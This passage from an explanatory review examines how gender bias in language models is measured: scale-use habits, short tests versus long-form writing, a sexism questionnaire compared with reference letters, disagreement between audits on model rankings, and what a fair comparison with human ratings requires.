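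A test with an obvious purpose may understate the stereotypes in a model's ordinary writing, whether or not the model detects that it is being tested. Gao and Kreiss do not claim that models detect this. Text about gender bias may use more neutral language, which the models then reproduce.

Translation can change results too. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) measured the gap between female and male scores on 16 items about emotionality in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. If the same items produced the largest gaps in every language, the correlations between languages would be close to 1. Across six models they averaged 0.44, ranging from −0.25 to 0.89, and only 15 of the 36 correlations were statistically significant. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because 16 items are too few for a precise correlation.

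### Habits of using a rating scale

Two models can give different ratings without having different stereotypes, because one tends to choose higher numbers. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated such habits from real disagreement by dividing each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + effect of the word + habit of the model + the model's own view of that word + noise

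Suppose a model rates "ribbon" 2, "poem" 3 and "hammer" 5 on a scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine). A second model that rates them 3, 4 and 6 has the same associations but rates each word one point higher. A third that rates them 2, 5 and 5 differs from the first only in its association for "poem".

Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, five times each, which produced 74.9 million ratings. Disagreement between models about particular words accounted for 34.0 per cent of the variation in gender ratings, a larger share than for any other property. The average share was 16.9 per cent, and the share for how positive or negative a word is was 4.8 per cent. The models therefore differ considerably in which words they rate as feminine or masculine, not just in how they use the scale.

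The 34 per cent is a share of the total variation, however, and most words, such as "table" and "Tuesday", have little to do with gender. If nearly all words are neutral, the models have less variation in common, and their differences make up a larger share. The five repetitions also used the same prompt, so a model's result for "poem" might change with different wording. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences persist when words appear in context, and whether they predict behaviour.

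The models' ratings correlated only moderately with people's, with averages across the 14 properties ranging from 0.48 to 0.67 depending on the model. Averaging five randomly sampled answers raised the correlation by 0.03 on average compared with taking the model's single most likely answer, but the most likely answer is easier to reproduce.

### Short tests and longer writing

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether a short test predicts bias in longer writing. Both the short test and the longer tasks used the same 40 jobs, half done mostly by women and half mostly by men. In the short test, a model reads a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers compare how likely the next word is to be male or female. In the longer tasks, the model writes a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do one of the jobs, a profile of a fictional user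 of a product, or a paragraph for someone learning English.

The researchers calculated three scores for each test. Neutrality is the average gap between men and women, whichever gender leads. Skew is the average lead of men over women. The stereotype score is the average lead of the gender that holds most of the real jobs in each occupation. If 80 per cent of a model's mechanics and 60 per cent of its nurses are men, men lead by 0.6 among mechanics and 0.2 among nurses. Neutrality and skew are both 0.4, but the stereotype score is (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.2, because men's lead among nurses goes against the stereotype.

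The table shows how closely the short test's ranking of models matched the ranking from each longer task.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12, and none is significant. They cover only seven models (three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM) because the short test needs next-word probabilities, which were not available for GPT-4 and Mixtral. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The least biased model on the short test also differed from the least biased model on the longer task in all nine comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, choosing models at random would produce no matches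 about a quarter of the time.

The short test may also have been particularly poor. "Accountant is" rarely comes before "he" or "his", so the score probably compares tiny probabilities. When Lum's team tried ten versions of the fragment with the Llama 2 models, the results varied more than they did across ten versions of each longer prompt. But averaging over the versions did not produce a clear link between the short test and the longer tasks.

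The longer tasks did not predict each other either. Across all nine models, the average correlation was 0.04 between stories and profiles, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between profiles and exercises. Unless these low correlations are mostly noise, no single test of gender bias can rank models accurately for all three uses. If a test correlated at 0.9 with both stories and profiles, for example, stories and profiles would have to correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. Kazemi and colleagues found a similar gap between models' direct answers and their scripts.

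### A sexism questionnaire and reference letters

Psychologists measure sexist attitudes with the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, a list of 22 statements. Some are hostile, such as "Women are too easily offended", and others are benevolent, such as "Women should be cherished and protected by men". In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to rate each statement on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then made small changes and counted how many answers stayed the same.

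| Change | Least consistent model | Most consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:" | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Rephrased statements | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Answer options in reverse order | 0.19 | 0.91 |

The 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 has the lowest figure for reversed options, and the 14-billion-parameter version has the highest. The smaller model's 0.19 is close to the one in six expected from picking answers at random. Earlier research suggests that reversing the options has little effect on people.

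Rephrasing affects people's answers. Jung and colleagues had 144 Americans answer both the original and rephrased statements, and all the models were about as consistent as people on the sexism inventory. The standard was lenient, since a model failed only if its consistency would have made it an outlier among the participants.

Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on a racism questionnaire (correlation 0.47). People show a similar relationship, so the scores are not just noise. In models, however, both questionnaires may mainly measure how thoroughly the models learned to reject offensive statements in post-training.

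To compare the scores with behaviour, the researchers had 16 of the models write reference letters for a woman called Kelly and a man called Joseph, in eight occupations and at three ages. They counted five groups of words, including agentic words such as "ambitious" and communal ones such as "warm". For each group, they divided the odds of such a word appearing in letters for the gender stereotypically linked to that group by the odds in letters for the other gender. The letter score is the average of the five ratios, and a score above 1 counts as stereotypical.

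All 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, but models with higher sexism scores on the questionnaire tended to write less stereotypical letters. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low questionnaire score and the highest letter score. Jung and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire does not reflect the models' behaviour and can be misleading.

The letter score has a serious flaw, because the published list of communal words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". The phrase "her work" therefore adds a communal word to the count, while "his work" adds none. Suppose two 300-word letters are identical except for the pronouns, and each has six ordinary communal words, ten possessives ("her" or "his") and two object pronouns ("her" or "him"). The woman's letter has 18 communal words and the man's has eight, which gives a ratio of (18 ÷ 282) ÷ (8 ÷ 292) = 2.33. If the other four ratios are 1, the letter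 score is 1.27, even though the letters contain no stereotype.

Some of the differences between models may come from how often they use a pronoun instead of the candidate's name. Eleven of the 16 scores lie between 1.56 and 1.69, so small errors can change the ranking. The study is weak evidence that models with low sexism scores write more sexist letters, and it does not show that the questionnaire predicts behaviour.

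### Detecting a stereotype and ranking models

A test can show that models have a stereotype even if it cannot identify which model has the strongest one. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) concluded this from ten tests of gender and occupation on ten leading models. The tests included ambiguous questions, pronouns, reference letters and a forced choice between equally qualified job candidates.

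Suppose three models give the stereotypical answer to 60, 62 and 64 per cent of 400 questions, where 50 per cent is neutral. The margin of error for each is about 5 percentage points. All three clearly follow the stereotype, but their order could easily be due to chance, and another equally good test might reverse it. Disagreement about rankings therefore does not prove that the tests are invalid. Other AI benchmarks have similar problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares model rankings on 56 benchmarks, set aside four because the models' scores were too similar and another four because the results depended on the format.

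Simple tests also need few resources, and they let researchers change a name or pronoun while keeping everything else the same, which is harder in a long story. Lum and colleagues stress that their results do not make existing benchmarks useless. But the Flan-T5 results show that even the direction of a stereotype can depend on the prompt. The direction is more trustworthy when it holds across several wordings, as it did on average in Bai's word-sorting tests.

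Human measures have similar weaknesses, as the dispute over the IAT shows. Psychologists get steadier results by averaging over many people. Averaging a model's answers over many different wordings of a prompt would be closer to this than running one prompt a thousand times, which averages out the randomness in the answers but not the effect of the wording.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model links "compassionate" with women more strongly than people do. Their study would need the following:

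- The same task. People and the model both rate words from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine), with the same instructions. Comparing a model's word sorting with people's reaction times would not work, as Bai and colleagues warn.
- The same items. Both rate "compassionate" and a set of neutral words such as "table", in the same language. The neutral words reveal habits of using the scale.
- The same scoring. People give "compassionate" 2.8 on average and the model gives it 2.2, so the model looks more stereotyped. But people rate the neutral words 4.0 and the model rates them 3.5. Relative to neutral words, "compassionate" is 1.2 points towards the feminine end for people and 1.3 for the model, which is almost the same.
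- A stated population. If the raters are 100 adults from across the United States, the result is about Americans. The human gender ratings that Kriegmair and Wulff used came from 829 people in the University of Glasgow community, so a model that differs from them might still match people elsewhere.
- A measure of human disagreement. If the standard deviation of people's ratings for "compassionate" is 1.2, the average of 100 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.24. The difference of 0.1 between the model and people is too small to mean anything.

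The model's figure of 1.3 should also be an average over several prompt wordings, reported with its range. If the figure varies from 0.7 to 1.9 depending on the wording, the researchers cannot say whether the model's stereotype is weaker or stronger than people's.

Wan and colleagues' study of physical descriptions meets most of these requirements, although it did not directly compare the gap between women and men in people's ratings with the gap in models' ratings. The researchers also measured the models' ratings in two ways, from the written answer and from the probabilities of the possible numbers, and got consistent results.
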